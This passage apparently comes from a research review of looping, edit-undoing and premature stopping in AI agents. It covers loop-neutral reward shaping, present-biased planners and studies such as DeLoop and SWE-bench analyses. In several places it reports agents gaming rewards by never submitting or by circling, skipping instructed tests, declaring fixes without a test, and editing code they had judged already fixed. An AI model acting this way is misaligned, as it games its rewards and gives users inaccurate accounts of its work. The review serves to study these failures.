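A proof from November 2026 shows exactly which progress rewards give an agent nothing for going in a circle. It comes from Chen, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *ViStep-RL*, a method for training agents that work with images. They measure progress as a number from 0 to 1, and let $F(x,y)$ be the reward for going from progress $x$ to progress $y$. They call the reward loop-neutral if its total is zero over every sequence that ends where it began. This is the case exactly when some function $h$ satisfies

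$$F(x,y)=h(y)-h(x).$$

One direction is easy. If the reward has this form, every intermediate value appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so the total for a circle is zero. For the other direction, suppose every circle has a total of zero, and define $h(x)=F(0,x)$:

1. Staying at 0 is a circle, so $F(0,0)=0$.
2. Going from 0 to $x$ and back is a circle, so $F(x,0)=-h(x)$.
3. Going from 0 to $x$, then to $y$, then back to 0 is a circle, so $h(x)+F(x,y)-h(y)=0$, which gives the formula.

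A reward equal to the current level of progress at every step fails this test, because the agent can keep earning it by staying where it is. Suppose a task has ten equal parts, the last of which is to submit the answer, and a limit of 200 steps. An agent that completed nine parts immediately and never submitted would collect $0.9\times 200=180$. One that made steady progress and finished at the last step would collect about 100. If the reward were instead the change in progress at each step, the agent that finished would collect a total of 1 and the other 0.9.

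Chen, Qin and colleagues trained a small vision-language model with each kind of reward. It fully completed 25.8% of 500 test episodes after training on changes in progress, 22.6% after training on the current level, and 23.8% after training with no progress reward. Rewarding the current level therefore seems to have been worse than giving no progress reward. Hu and colleagues made a similar comparison with terminal tasks and found that rewarding the level at every turn led to longer runs, more of which used up the model's context before it submitted anything.

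A loop-neutral reward doesn't charge for circles, however. If the agent in the 100-piece task loses 0.01 for each piece it removes and gains 0.01 for each piece it adds, removing a piece and putting it back comes to zero. Only the lost steps can hurt it. Hu and colleagues use a reward of this kind:

$$R = \begin{cases}1+0.25\,\Phi(s_T) & \text{if the agent succeeds}\\ 0.25\,\Phi(s_T) & \text{if it fails,}\end{cases}$$

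where $\Phi(s_T)$ is progress in the final state. Like an outcome reward, it ignores the route. In the 100-piece task, an agent with $p=0.4$ ends with about 42 pieces and so earns about 0.1, and an agent with $p=0.3$ earns about 0.28. Training could now favor fewer removals even among agents that almost never finish. But agents with $p=0$ and $p=0.1$ both earn 1.25, so the partial credit doesn't help to distinguish them.

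This reward also departs from the shaping theorem by keeping the potential at the end of a run, so the agent gets some reward for unfinished work. Other developers depart from the theorem because they don't know the true potentials. *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) notes that exact shaping is rarely practical in complex environments, so many methods use learned estimates of progress and give up the theorem's guarantee. Such a reward may let an agent gain reward by going in circles, and the agent could discover this even if no one intended it.

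The theorem about loop-neutral rewards resembles a result about preferences and utility. No utility function can represent preferences that contain a cycle, but one always exists for strict preferences without a cycle over a finite number of options. Comparisons between two things at a time come from a single scale when rewards are loop-neutral, just as they do when such preferences have no cycle.

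Loop neutrality is stricter than requiring that the favored moves never form a circle, because the rewards around any loop must also sum to zero. Klassen's faulty reward, for example, adds 3 for a move forward and nothing for a move back. The moves it favors all lead toward the goal, so they never form a circle, and the positions can be ranked from those moves alone. Yet an agent would still gain reward by circling.

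### Planners who overweight the present

In these examples, the agent goes in circles either at random or because doing so earns reward. Jon Kleinberg and Sigal Oren's *Time-Inconsistent Planning* (2014) studies planners whose preferences reverse predictably. It models a task as a network of situations joined by one-way steps, each with a cost. The planner counts the cost of its next step in full but multiplies all later costs by a number $\beta$ below 1. Economists call this present bias. After each step, the planner compares the remaining routes again in the same way.

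One of their networks has three routes from the start $s$ to the target $t$. The first step of each route costs 16 if it leads to $a$ and 8 if it leads to $c$. With $\beta=\tfrac12$, the planner judges the routes as follows:

| Route | Cost of each step | True total | As judged at $s$ | As judged at $c$ |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| $s$–$a$–$b$–$t$ | 16, 2, 2 | 20 | 18 | not available |
| $s$–$c$–$d$–$t$ | 8, 8, 8 | 24 | 16 | 12 |
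| $s$–$c$–$e$–$t$ | 8, 2, 16 | 26 | 17 | 10 |

At $s$, the route through $d$ seems to have the lowest total, so the planner goes to $c$, planning to continue to $d$. At $c$, the next step toward $d$ counts as its full 8, while the step to $e$ counts as only 2 and the 16 after it counts as 8. So the planner switches to the route through $e$. It learned nothing new on the way, so the switch is a preference reversal.

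The planner uses 26 units, although it could have used 20. The reversal accounts for only 2 of the extra 6, since its original plan would have used 24. The other 4 come from the same bias, which had already affected its choice of the original plan. Whether the reversal lowers an outcome reward again depends on the budget. With a budget of 30, the planner still reaches the target and loses no reward. With a budget of 25, the original plan would have succeeded, but the reversal makes the planner fail.

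The cost can be much larger. Suppose the planner can finish now or wait, waiting has no cost, and each delay multiplies the cost of finishing by 1.5. With $\beta=\tfrac12$, finishing now at a cost of 1 looks worse than finishing next time at a cost of 1.5, which counts as 0.75. The planner faces the same comparison each time, so it always intends to finish at the next opportunity and keeps waiting until it has no choice. The cost of finishing is about 58 times the original after 10 delays and about 3,300 times after 20. Kleinberg and Oren proved that the worst possible cost grows exponentially with the size of the network, and that any network with such a high cost must contain a large copy of this pattern of delay. The planner never repeats a situation or undoes anything, so a search for loops or reverted files would find nothing.

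Present bias can also make a planner quit a task too early. Say a task has two steps costing 1 and 4, with a reward of 7 at the end. With $\beta=\tfrac12$, the planner judges the total cost at the start to be $1+2=3$ and the reward to be 3.5, so it takes the first step. The remaining step then counts at its full cost of 4, but the reward still counts as 3.5, so the planner quits. It has lost 1, whereas finishing would have given it a net gain of 2.

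Removing an option can help such a planner. Kleinberg and Oren describe a student who has three weeks to complete two projects. A week takes 1 unit of effort with no project, 4 with one and 9 with both, and completing the course is worth 16. With $\beta=\tfrac12$, the student puts off both projects until the last week, then drops the course because the discounted reward of 8 is less than the effort of 9. If the instructor requires one project by the end of the second week, the student finishes the course. A harness that makes an agent complete part of its work by a certain step could similarly help an agent that has this kind of bias.

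These planners don't foresee that they will change their minds. *Present-Biased Optimization* (2020) describes later work by Kleinberg, Oren and Manish Raghavan on "sophisticated" planners, who take their bias into account. The model doesn't imply that reinforcement learning produces present bias. An ordinary discount factor reduces a reward by the same proportion for each step of delay, so two later rewards keep their order as they come closer. A planner with such a discount and no present bias sticks to its plan.

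### Opposite choices in separate episodes

All of these losses occur within a single episode. If an agent builds the program with library A in one episode and library B in another, and both programs pass, each episode earns full reward. The agent starts the second episode with a fresh copy of the original files, so it has nothing to undo.

An ordinary training objective has no place for a cost of disagreement between the two runs. For $M$ episodes with trajectories $\tau_1,\ldots,\tau_M$, it is the expected value of

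$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}R(\tau_i),$$

and each term depends on only one episode. The methods that Ma and colleagues build on do compare attempts at the same task, but they compare only the rewards. If some attempts use A, others use B, and all succeed, the comparison gives no reason to prefer either library.

Even circular preferences need not lower the reward in this setting. Suppose the agent chooses library A over B, B over C, and C over A, with each choice in a separate episode. If the grader accepts any of the three libraries, the agent earns full reward every time. Someone who could trade with the agent across episodes might exploit these preferences, but training contains no such trades.

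If the grader does score one library higher, it rewards choosing that library rather than consistency. Suppose a program earns 1 with library A and 0.8 with library B. An agent that chooses between them with equal probability before each run averages 0.9, while an agent with a stable preference for B averages 0.8. Training would favor the inconsistent agent over the one that always chooses B, but it would favor an agent that always chooses A over both.

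A developer can link episodes on purpose, as Thornley and colleagues did when they made the reward for a run depend on the lengths of earlier runs. Episodes can also become linked in use when they weren't linked in training. For example, a company may have an agent work on the same code every day. On Monday the agent moves the code to library B, and on Tuesday, in a new session, it moves the code back. Each session may pass its own tests, but the company has paid for two migrations and has the program it started with. Training on single sessions would not have penalized this. If both days' work had been one training episode with a single final score and a tight limit, the agent could have lost the reward by moving the code back and forth.

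## Loops, undone edits and abandoned aims in recorded runs

An agent's log shows what it repeated, deleted or left unfinished, but rarely why. *DeLoop*, the most detailed study of repetition in such logs, uses the strict definition of a loop, which counts even one repeated call with the same result. Chen and colleagues tested agents mainly on CodeGym, which turns coding problems into tasks that take many small tool calls. The agent has 30 turns to inspect the problem, act on it and submit an answer, which a grader compares with the correct one.

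### How often agents repeat themselves

Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, looped in 29.0% of 300 test tasks when it had its full history. The rate rose to 57.3% when the harness compressed histories longer than 4,096 tokens, and to 64.7% when the limit was 2,048 tokens. To compress a history, the harness kept the instructions and the six latest messages and had the same model summarize everything in between. With compression at 4,096 tokens, about a quarter of the model's actions were repeats, up from 7%. The model itself made the repeated calls, so they weren't the kind of harness bug that IAL-Scan looks for.

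Compression also raised the loop rate of Qwen3-32B, from 26.0% to 38.5%, but Llama-3.1-8B looped in about 44% of tasks with or without it. The loop rate of Gemini 3.1 Pro, a much stronger model, rose from 21.3% to 34.3%. On the 139 tasks where compression took place, Chen and colleagues report that its loop rate rose more steeply, from 33.1% to 61.9%. That comparison probably exaggerates the effect, because loops lengthen runs, and longer runs are more likely to trigger compression.

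Loops were more common late in a run. With compression, repeats rose from 4% of Qwen3-8B's first five steps to 43% of steps 16 to 20. With the full history, they rose from 2% to 14%. The agent may get worse as a run goes on, but runs that last that long are also more likely to have been stuck already.

Chen and colleagues also looked for cases where an agent switched from one argument to another and back within three calls. This resembles circling between options more closely than repeating a single call does. It occurred in about 3% of tasks, with or without compression.

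### What a missing record does

To find out why compression causes loops, Chen and colleagues took 300 points in compressed runs where Qwen3-8B was about to act. They made two versions of the history at each point, one with the model's latest tool call and its result and one without them, and sampled the next action eight times from each. The model repeated the call in 3.3% of samples when the history included it and in 48.8% when it didn't. This repetition looks more like forgetting than a change of preference.

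A second experiment used 150 points at which the model had looped. When the history showed only that the model had proposed the call but not run it, the model made the call 73.9% of the time, as often as it did before its first call. Stating what the call would return lowered this rate to 29.0%, and a record of the actual call and its result lowered it to 16.5%.

At 80 other points, repeating the call was reasonable because an earlier attempt had returned something different. The model repeated the call 51.7% of the time at these points, even with the record in view. So it used the record to avoid pointless repeats more than useful ones.

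A record doesn't prevent every loop, however. In 25.2% of compressed runs, the model repeated a call even though its context still held a verbatim record of it, which is close to the 29.0% with the full history. In another 32.1%, it repeated only calls that a summary had replaced. Compression therefore seems to cause loops by removing records, in addition to those the model would get into anyway. When the summaries included a ledger of the actions already tried, the model looped in 62.7% of tasks, slightly more than with ordinary summaries.

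### Training an agent on its own loops

Since notes weren't enough, Chen and colleagues changed the model. In the agent's own runs, they paired each looping action with the first later action in the same run that was a different call and not a repeat. In the server-counting task, for example, the looping action is the repeated search for an unvisited server, and the later action marks that server as visited. Both actions are matched with the history $x$ from just before the loop, so the training compares two actions the agent could have taken at that point.

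The training method is direct preference optimization, or DPO. It minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right),$$

where $y^-$ is the looping action, $y^+$ the later one, $\pi_\theta$ the model in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ a frozen copy of the original. The function $\sigma$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ controls how far the model may move from the original. The loss falls as $y^+$ becomes more likely relative to $y^-$. The "preference" in the method's name is the trainer's preference for one action over another, and has nothing to do with how the agent ranks outcomes.

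The runs don't need to be graded. Even a failing agent usually does something new eventually, so 82.6% of the 8,000 pairs for Qwen3-8B came from runs that failed the task.

After training, Qwen3-8B looped in 6.1% of tasks, down from 57.3%. It had mostly learned to avoid looping actions. At 250 points where the original model had looped, the share of looping actions fell from 15.6% to 6.0%, but the model took the recorded way out of the loop no more often than before. It submitted an answer at 24.0% of these points, up from 3.6%.

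Chen and colleagues compared this with other ways of training the same model:

| Training signal | Tasks with a loop | Tasks solved | Steps per task |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No training | 57.3% | 25.1% | 15.0 |
| Pairs from the agent's own loops | 6.1% | 25.9% | 4.7 |
| Penalty for each looping step | 15.0% | 24.7% | 6.4 |
| One loop-based reward per episode | 47.3% | 25.3% | 13.5 |
| Pairs ranked by task success | 34.7% | 25.7% | 11.0 |
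| Imitation of solved runs | 42.7% | 21.3% | 10.6 |
| Reward for matching a reference action | 52.7% | 25.0% | 14.2 |

Two methods used reinforcement learning to reduce loops. Penalizing each looping step removed most of them, but giving a single reward per episode, which treats every step in the episode alike, removed few.

With the pairs ranked by task success, the loop rate fell by about two fifths, even though the labels didn't identify loops and the rejected action in each pair was a random step from a failed run. Information about success therefore seems to reduce loops somewhat, though much less than labelling them directly does. This is only indirect evidence about what outcome rewards select for, because Chen and colleagues didn't run reinforcement learning on task success.

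### Fewer loops, but not always more success

Looping runs failed more often than other runs in all six models for which Chen and colleagues made the comparison. Qwen3-8B failed 85% of its looping runs and 68% of the others, while Gemini 3.1 Pro failed 48% of its looping runs and 12% of the others. If the loops caused these differences, removing them from a task should make Qwen3-8B 17 percentage points more likely to solve it. Training removed loops from about 51% of the model's tasks, so its overall success rate should have risen by almost 9 percentage points. It actually rose by 0.8 points, from 25.1% to 25.9%.

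For Qwen3-14B, the same calculation predicts a gain of 7.1 points, and the actual gain was 7.2, from 45.1% to 52.3%. The close match may be partly luck, since training changed more than the loops. Qwen3-32B's loop rate fell from 38.5% to 12.9%, and its success rate rose from 37.7% to 44.8%, recovering most of the 9 points it had lost to compression.

The smallest model, Qwen3-8B, gained little from training. On 164 of the 300 tasks, the trained version answered within four steps on average. It solved 30.1% of its runs on those tasks, the same share as the original model, but took 2.7 steps per solved run instead of 13.0. About ten of the original model's steps per solved run were therefore unnecessary, which scoring only the final answer would not have revealed. The larger models may have made better use of the steps they saved, since the trained 32B model still took 8.8 steps per task, but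 Chen and colleagues don't test this.

In other experiments, success rose even though the loop rate did not fall. More randomness in Qwen3-8B's choices raised its loop rate to 63.3% and its success rate to 29.3%. Training only on pairs from other kinds of tasks left the loop rate at 55.3% but raised success to 31.3%. These are single runs on 300 tasks, so a difference of a few points could be chance. But neither result suggests that the loop rate is a good guide to how many tasks an agent will solve.

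In another experiment, the harness refused to run repeated calls and instead returned the earlier result with a warning. The model still proposed repeated calls in 71.3% of tasks, and its success rate barely changed. This is a weak test of whether loops do harm, because each refused call still used up a turn.

Outside CodeGym, Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on pairs from several kinds of tasks. On AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday tasks across apps, its loop rate fell from 73.7% to 40.9%, and its success rate fell from 7.0% to 5.8%. On 830 web-research questions, its loop rate fell from 22.4% to 1.2% and its accuracy stayed the same.

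### Code that agents delete and write again

Jiang, Sabouri and colleagues (2026), in *Your Wish Is My Commit*, measured how often five models undid their own edits when repeatedly asked to refactor code, which means tidying it without changing what it does. The models worked on 50 short programs for standard algorithms and 10 larger student projects, all of them already clean. On each of ten turns, a simulated user asked for more refactoring without saying what to change.

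The researchers counted the classes and methods that an agent created and later deleted. On the algorithm programs, the average per program was 13.0 for GPT-5.4, 7.8 for GPT-5.4 mini, 3.7 for Claude Opus 4.8, 2.4 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 1.5 for GPT-5.5. Agents restored something they had deleted much less often. GPT-5.4 mini had the highest average, at 1.32 times per program, while both Claude models averaged 0.02. The deletion counts probably include some harmless changes, because a method that the agent creates and later renames counts as deleted under the formula.

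The user asked these agents for changes on every turn, so they had a reason to keep making them. An agent with a stable preference for doing what the user asks could extract a method on turn 3 and fold it back in on turn 6 because it had run out of useful changes. Standard measures of code quality improved mostly on the first turn and hardly at all afterward. When Jiang and colleagues varied GPT-5.5's reasoning effort on one program, higher effort led to more deleting and rewriting.

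The models also resumed editing after deciding to stop. On the algorithm programs, Opus 4.8 first left the code unchanged on about the third turn, earlier than any other model. But the user kept asking, and Opus then changed 6.7 times as many lines as the original program contained.

On the student projects, Opus edited the code in 71.7% of the turns in which it seemed to say that no change was needed. This figure is hard to interpret because Jiang and colleagues found such statements with a keyword search, which they tuned to pick out turns without edits. When a flagged turn does contain an edit, the agent may have contradicted itself or the search may have matched an ordinary remark, and the measure counts both as contradictions.

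A higher rate comes from systems that search for better programs by having a language model repeatedly revise earlier ones. Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues analyzed 121 runs of such systems, each 100 rounds long, in *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (2026). In the median run, about 30% of the lines the model added matched lines deleted by an earlier revision in the same lineage. The median gap between deletion and return was five rounds. In one run, a line that set a cooling rate to 0.99992 was replaced by one that set it to 0.99988, returned a few rounds later, then disappeared and returned again.

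The main text describes the returning lines as exact copies, but according to an appendix, the rate also includes changes to comments or spacing and lines that differ only in their numbers. The rate rose over the course of 118 of the 121 runs. Some of that rise is expected, because deleted lines accumulate and each new line has more to match.

Each round in these systems is a separate model call, with a prompt containing the program to revise and selected examples and summaries. A model that restores a line may have no way of knowing that another call removed it, or why. The 30% therefore measures how much a search repeats itself rather than how often a single agent changes its mind. Pelleriti and colleagues suggest that showing the model what earlier rounds deleted might reduce the cycling.

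Restoring old lines also does little harm to the search beyond taking time, because the search keeps the best program it has found. In the median run, only four to six revisions led from the starting program to the best one, so most of the 100 rounds contributed nothing to the final program, whether or not they restored old lines.

*Process-Centric Analysis of Agentic Software Systems* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines ordinary coding runs for edit reversions, in which an agent restores code that it had successfully changed. Across 4,000 attempts at SWE-bench problems, made by four models in two harnesses, failed attempts had more edit reversions than successful ones. But in the paper's own example, the agent edits a file, sees several tests fail and restores the original, so the count includes plans revised in response to test results.

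Liu and colleagues also describe an agent with the opposite fault. It failed 183 times to replace text in one file before it reached its spending limit. Its aim seems to have been stable throughout, and it would have done better to change its plan.

### Leaving part of the job undone

The DeLoop experiments provide an unusually clear case of an agent giving up too early, which is hard to tell from a log. With a higher learning rate, the same training reduced Qwen3-8B's loops to 0.7% of tasks, but the model answered after 1.6 steps on average and solved 19.3% of tasks. With a $\beta$ of 0.01 instead of the usual 0.05, it answered after about two steps and solved 16.3%. The untrained model solved 25.1%, so the trained models were giving up on tasks they could have solved.

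Chen and colleagues prove a simple result that helps to explain this. Suppose compression hides so much that every action the agent takes afterward has at least a probability $\delta$ of being a repeat. Let $W$ be the number of those actions, leaving aside calls that only inspect the problem or submit the answer. The expected number of repeats is then at least $\delta\,E[W]$. If training holds it to at most $\varepsilon$, it follows that

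$$E[W]\le\frac{\varepsilon}{\delta}.$$

With $\delta=0.2$ and $\varepsilon=0.4$, the agent can take only two such actions on average. An agent that can't tell new actions from repeated ones can stop looping only by doing less. To keep working without looping, it has to get better at telling them apart, which lowers $\delta$.

Stopping an agent that seems stuck can also be premature. In one test, the harness ended the episode whenever a detector flagged Qwen3-8B as stuck. The success rate fell from 25.1% to 21.7%, so some of the stopped runs would probably have recovered.

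Coding agents often skip steps they were told to do. SWE-agent, one of the two harnesses Liu and colleagues studied, tells the model to find the relevant code, reproduce the error, fix it and then test the fix. On one problem, DeepSeek-V3 made a single edit and submitted it without running a test. The fix was correct, so a reward based only on the outcome would have reinforced the shortcut. Across the 4,000 attempts, successful runs almost always ended in the testing phase, while failed runs often ended with the agent still searching or editing. Some of those agents may have run out of money or turns rather than abandoned the test.

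Shu, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *What Resolve Rate Hides*, found that skipping a final test is a poor predictor of failure. They applied fixed rules to 2,500 attempts at SWE-bench problems, covering five combinations of model and harness. Agents ran no test in their last few actions in 63.2% of successful runs and 58.2% of failed ones. They declared the problem fixed without a successful test after their last edit in 7.6% of successful runs and 9.5% of failed ones. These figures don't show that the agents abandoned an aim, because an agent that never runs a test may never have aimed to run one.

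### Hard tasks produce both loops and failures

Most of these studies report that wasteful behavior is more common in runs that fail. Difficult tasks could produce both the waste and the failures, so this pattern doesn't show that one causes the other. Suppose half of an agent's tasks are easy and half are hard, and that looping has no effect on failure within either group. On easy tasks the agent loops 20% of the time and fails 10% of the time. On hard tasks it loops 70% of the time and fails 70% of the time. Across all tasks, runs with looping fail 57% of the time and runs without it fail 26% of the time. Many of the gaps that Chen and colleagues found are about this large.

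Shu and colleagues warn about this, and their data make it possible to estimate how much difficulty matters. They looked for several patterns, four of which are relevant here:

- A search loop is at least ten searches or file reads in a row without an edit or a test.
- Re-reading means opening the same file three times within ten actions without editing it.
- Edit oscillation means reading a file, making an edit that fails or that the agent later overwrites, and reading the file again, at least twice.
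- Phase oscillation means switching at least three times between the same two phases of work within six actions.

The first two draw on the idea of thrashing, but they detect long spells of reading, which a large, unfamiliar program may require. Phase oscillation is closer to plan switching, but an agent that alternates between fixing and testing would also trigger it. None of the four can establish that the agent switched between rival plans.

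SWE-bench Verified, the set of problems that Shu and colleagues used, sorts problems by how long a person needs to fix them. Search loops occurred in 34.2% of runs on problems that take under 15 minutes, 49.5% on those that take up to an hour, and 67.6% on longer ones. The 1,815 successful runs included 821 easy, 905 medium and 89 hard ones, and the 685 failed runs included 149, 400 and 136. If search loops depended only on the difficulty level, one would expect them in

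$$\frac{821(34.2)+905(49.5)+89(67.6)}{1815}\approx 43.5\%$$

of successful runs and

$$\frac{149(34.2)+400(49.5)+136(67.6)}{685}\approx 49.8\%$$

of failed ones. That is a gap of 6.3 points, against an actual gap of 15.0. The same calculation for the other patterns gives the following:

| Pattern | Successful runs | Failed runs | Actual gap | Gap expected from difficulty alone |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
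| Search loop | 41.1% | 56.1% | 15.0 | 6.3 |
| Re-reading | 34.0% | 44.7% | 10.7 | 5.4 |
| Edit oscillation | 5.0% | 8.8% | 3.8 | 1.8 |
| Phase oscillation | 23.4% | 29.6% | 6.2 | 3.3 |

So three rough levels of difficulty account for between two fifths and a little over half of each gap. Finer levels would probably account for more, since a 15-minute repair and a one-hour repair both count as medium. The behavior itself could cause the rest.

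Failure could also cause loops and reversals, rather than result from them. An agent stops once it solves its problem, so one that hasn't solved it keeps going and has more chances to repeat itself or undo its work.

The DeLoop data also give a reason for caution about blaming failures on loops. With the full history, the odds of failure were 1.62 times as high on tasks with an exact loop as on tasks without one, but they were 2.00 times as high on tasks where the agent repeated a call and got a new result. A call that returns new information probably didn't cause the failure. More likely, such calls are common on tasks that need many steps.

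Edit oscillation, the pattern closest to undoing one's own work, was not consistently linked to failure. When Shu and colleagues applied the same rules to a second, harder benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, edit oscillation was more common in successful runs than in failed ones. Search loops were still more common in failed runs.

Shu and colleagues matched failed runs with successful runs on the same problem by a different combination of model and harness, which removes differences in problem difficulty. In every set of comparisons, failed runs differed from successful ones more often in which files they examined or changed than in unstable rewrites and repeated errors (95.0% versus 37.6% for one pair of settings). This suggests that working in the wrong files is a more common difference than instability, though the two agents in each comparison also differed in other ways.

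The best test is to interfere with the behavior and change nothing else. Training on loops is an imperfect test because it also makes agents answer sooner. Liu and colleagues built a monitor that detects when an agent repeats a cycle or skips part of its instructions. The monitor then discards the latest step and sends the model a description of the problem. They tried it on 86 cases in which earlier runs had repeatedly run into problems. Nearly all the cycles disappeared, and solved cases rose from 9 to 19.

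However, they held the unmonitored agents to a stricter standard. An unmonitored agent got credit for a case only if it solved it in all of its two or three problematic runs, while the monitored agent had to solve it once. An agent with a 30% chance of success on each independent try succeeds twice only 9% of the time, so the stricter rule could by itself produce a gap as large as the one they found. The saving in steps is more certain. With the monitor, runs by the small model Devstral took 40 steps on average instead of 100.

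## Whether these failures are changes of preference or losses of memory

At least five things could make a coding agent move its program to library B and then, without new information, back to library A. The harness may have dropped the record of the first move. The history may contain so many migrations that another one is the most likely continuation of the text. The agent may tend to edit whatever code a user mentions, even if the code doesn't need it. Training may have given it two tendencies that favor different libraries, and neither consistently outweighs the other. Or the agent may now prefer a program built on A, although it preferred one built on B an hour ago.

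These explanations make different predictions about what happens if someone steps in just before the second move and either restores the record of what the agent did or restates its aim:

| Explanation | Record restored | Aim restated |
|---|---|---|
| Lost record | The agent stays with B | Little change, unless the aim was missing too |
| Pattern in the text | Little change, or more switching, because the record contains the pattern | Some improvement if the new text breaks the pattern |
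| Bias towards acting | Little change | Little change, unless the new wording allows the agent to leave the code alone |
| Conflict between trained tendencies | Little change | Little change, because the agent already has the aim in view |
| Changed preference | Little change | The agent returns to the aim only if it still prefers to follow instructions |

### Missing records and repeated patterns

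Lost records explain many simple loops, as the DeLoop experiments showed by removing calls from an agent's history. But agents also loop when their record is complete. Zenkri and Brock (2026), in *Probing an Embodied LLM*, studied a language model that directs a robot arm to open a lockbox, a puzzle with four moving parts called joints. Each joint has two positions, and the agent has to learn by trial how each joint's ability to move depends on the others. It has 20 steps to move the target joint.

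With OpenAI's o1 choosing the moves, the agent solved 8 of 10 trials whether it received camera images, images with depth, or an exact written description of the joints. It reached that success rate in 11 steps with ordinary images and 15 with the description. But it misread the results of its moves about 22% of the time with the images and only 5% with the description.

Zenkri and Brock suspected that the mistakes were helping, so they added some on purpose. In a simulation with GPT-4o, they reversed the reported outcome of each move with a fixed probability, so the agent might read that a joint had moved when it hadn't. The agent succeeded in 23.3% of trials with accurate reports, and its success rate peaked at about 66% when 40% of the reports were wrong. Action loops, meaning sequences of at least three moves that occur twice, appeared in roughly 80% of trials with accurate reports and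 in about a quarter fewer when 40% of the reports were wrong.

One explanation is that when a joint fails to move, the next description is the same as the last, so the agent has nothing new to respond to and repeats its moves. A false report interrupts the repetition. Restoring the agent's record wouldn't help, because the record is already complete.

The loop figures are weak evidence for this. An agent that picked joints at random for 20 steps would repeat some sequence of three moves in roughly three quarters of trials, so a rate of 80% is close to chance. Success may also have reduced the loops, since a solved trial ends early. The rise in success is stronger evidence. A report that is wrong 40% of the time carries only about 3% of the information in an accurate one, so an agent that did better with such reports than with accurate ones must have been using the accurate ones badly. Zenkri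 and Brock present loops only as a possible mechanism and note that both models were already out of date.

A model can keep trying new approaches even when its observations don't change. Anthropic describes a run in which Claude Mythos Preview, one of its later models, got no output from a tool. The model made 847 attempts, but it kept devising new workarounds, such as writing the output into file names. It wasted many steps while pursuing the same aim throughout.

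### Editing code that already works

Wang-Lin, Isopoussu and Mahon (2026), in *If It's Not Buggy, Don't Fix It*, had two small models repeatedly check the same program for bugs. The experiment used 40 programs for each of 20 competition problems. Some programs were correct and some were not, and they were typically about 40 lines long. The prompt included a warning that the program might contain no bugs. In one setup, the model could make a single edit or answer that there was nothing to fix. In another, it wrote out the whole corrected file. The resulting program became the input for the next turn, and hidden tests checked each version.

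The damage rate is the chance that a turn breaks a correct program, and the repair rate is the chance that it fixes an incorrect one. In runs that started from correct programs, with randomness switched off, the rates per turn were as follows:

| Model and type of edit | Damage rate | Repair rate |
|---|---:|---:|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, single edit | 29.3% | 6.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, whole file | 16.5% | 4.0% |
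| Qwen2.5-7B, single edit | 42.4% | 4.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, whole file | 9.9% | 1.6% |

If the rates in the first row stayed constant, the share of correct programs would eventually settle at

$$\frac{0.062}{0.062+0.293}\approx 17\%.$$

The models kept reporting bugs in programs that passed every test. This is better evidence of a bias towards acting than a high damage rate, which could arise just because breaking a program is easier than fixing one. In runs that started from incorrect programs, Gemini's whole-file edits did slightly more good than harm, with a repair rate of 10.1% and a damage rate of 7.3%.

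Some runs ended in a cycle. In one, Gemini changed a length in a formula from $l-k+1$ to $l-k$, then changed it back on the next turn. Both times, its explanation supported the version it was removing.

The prompt contained only the current program and no earlier versions, so a missing record is part of the cause. With randomness switched off, the model is also a fixed function $f$ that turns each version of the code into the next:

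$$C_{n+1}=f(C_n).$$

If $f$ turns A into B and B into A, the program alternates between them forever, even though the model never changes.

To find out what drives the editing, Wang-Lin and colleagues looked inside Qwen2.5-7B. They collected a set $P$ of programs that the model confidently judged to have a bug and a set $N$ that it confidently judged to have none. They then took the difference between the model's average internal activations $\mathbf h$ on the two sets:

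$$\mathbf v=\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{C\in P}\mathbf h(C)-\frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{C\in N}\mathbf h(C).$$

Subtracting half of $\mathbf v$ from the activations while the model worked stopped all editing, so the model neither broke correct programs nor fixed incorrect ones. When half of $\mathbf v$ was added instead, the model edited for slightly more rounds, until it tried to replace code that wasn't in the file.

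This signal controls editing, but it responds to imagined bugs as well as real ones. The cause may therefore be a false belief rather than a bias towards acting, since a model that believes a program is broken has a reason to edit it.

Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, offer a way to separate the two. They gave agents 200 bug reports from SWE-bench after applying the correct fix, so the right response was to leave the code alone. The project's history showed the fix as its latest change. Even so, the five models they tested made unnecessary changes in 35 to 65% of cases. How often two of the models left the code alone depended on the instructions:

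| Instructions | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---:|---:|
| The bug report only | 65.0% | 60.5% |
| Edit the code to address the report | 56.5% | 36.5% |
| Reproduce the bug, then fix it | 65.5% | 47.5% |
| Reproduce the bug, and make no changes if it is gone | 80.5% | 88.5% |

Under the last two sets of instructions, Sonnet 4.6 recognized at similar rates that the bug was already fixed (79.5% and 81.0% of runs). But it left the code alone more often when the instructions treated that as an acceptable result. So it sometimes edited code it had correctly judged to be fixed, and a false belief can't explain those edits.

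The problem got worse when Gloaguen and colleagues removed the project's history and the ready-made test setup. Given only the bug report, Sonnet 4.6 then left the code alone in 50.0% of runs, down from 65.0%. Giving GPT-5.4 mini more time to reason made no significant difference.

Capable models also differ in how much they tend to edit. *When Models Edit Too Much* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 at high effort repaired 82.3% of faulty programs, but made more than four times as much unnecessary change as Claude Opus 4.7.

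Agents don't always lean towards acting, though. When Gloaguen and colleagues applied a faulty fix instead of the correct one, Sonnet 4.6 left the code alone in 70.7% of cases and GPT-5.4 mini in 77.3%, even when given only the bug report. The instructions that allowed them to make no changes raised these figures to 81.3% and 93.6%. The agents seem to be poor at judging whether a fix works, so the wording of the task seems to influence whether they edit the code or leave it alone. An agent with a stable preference for giving users what they ask for could behave the same way.

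### Two trained answers at once

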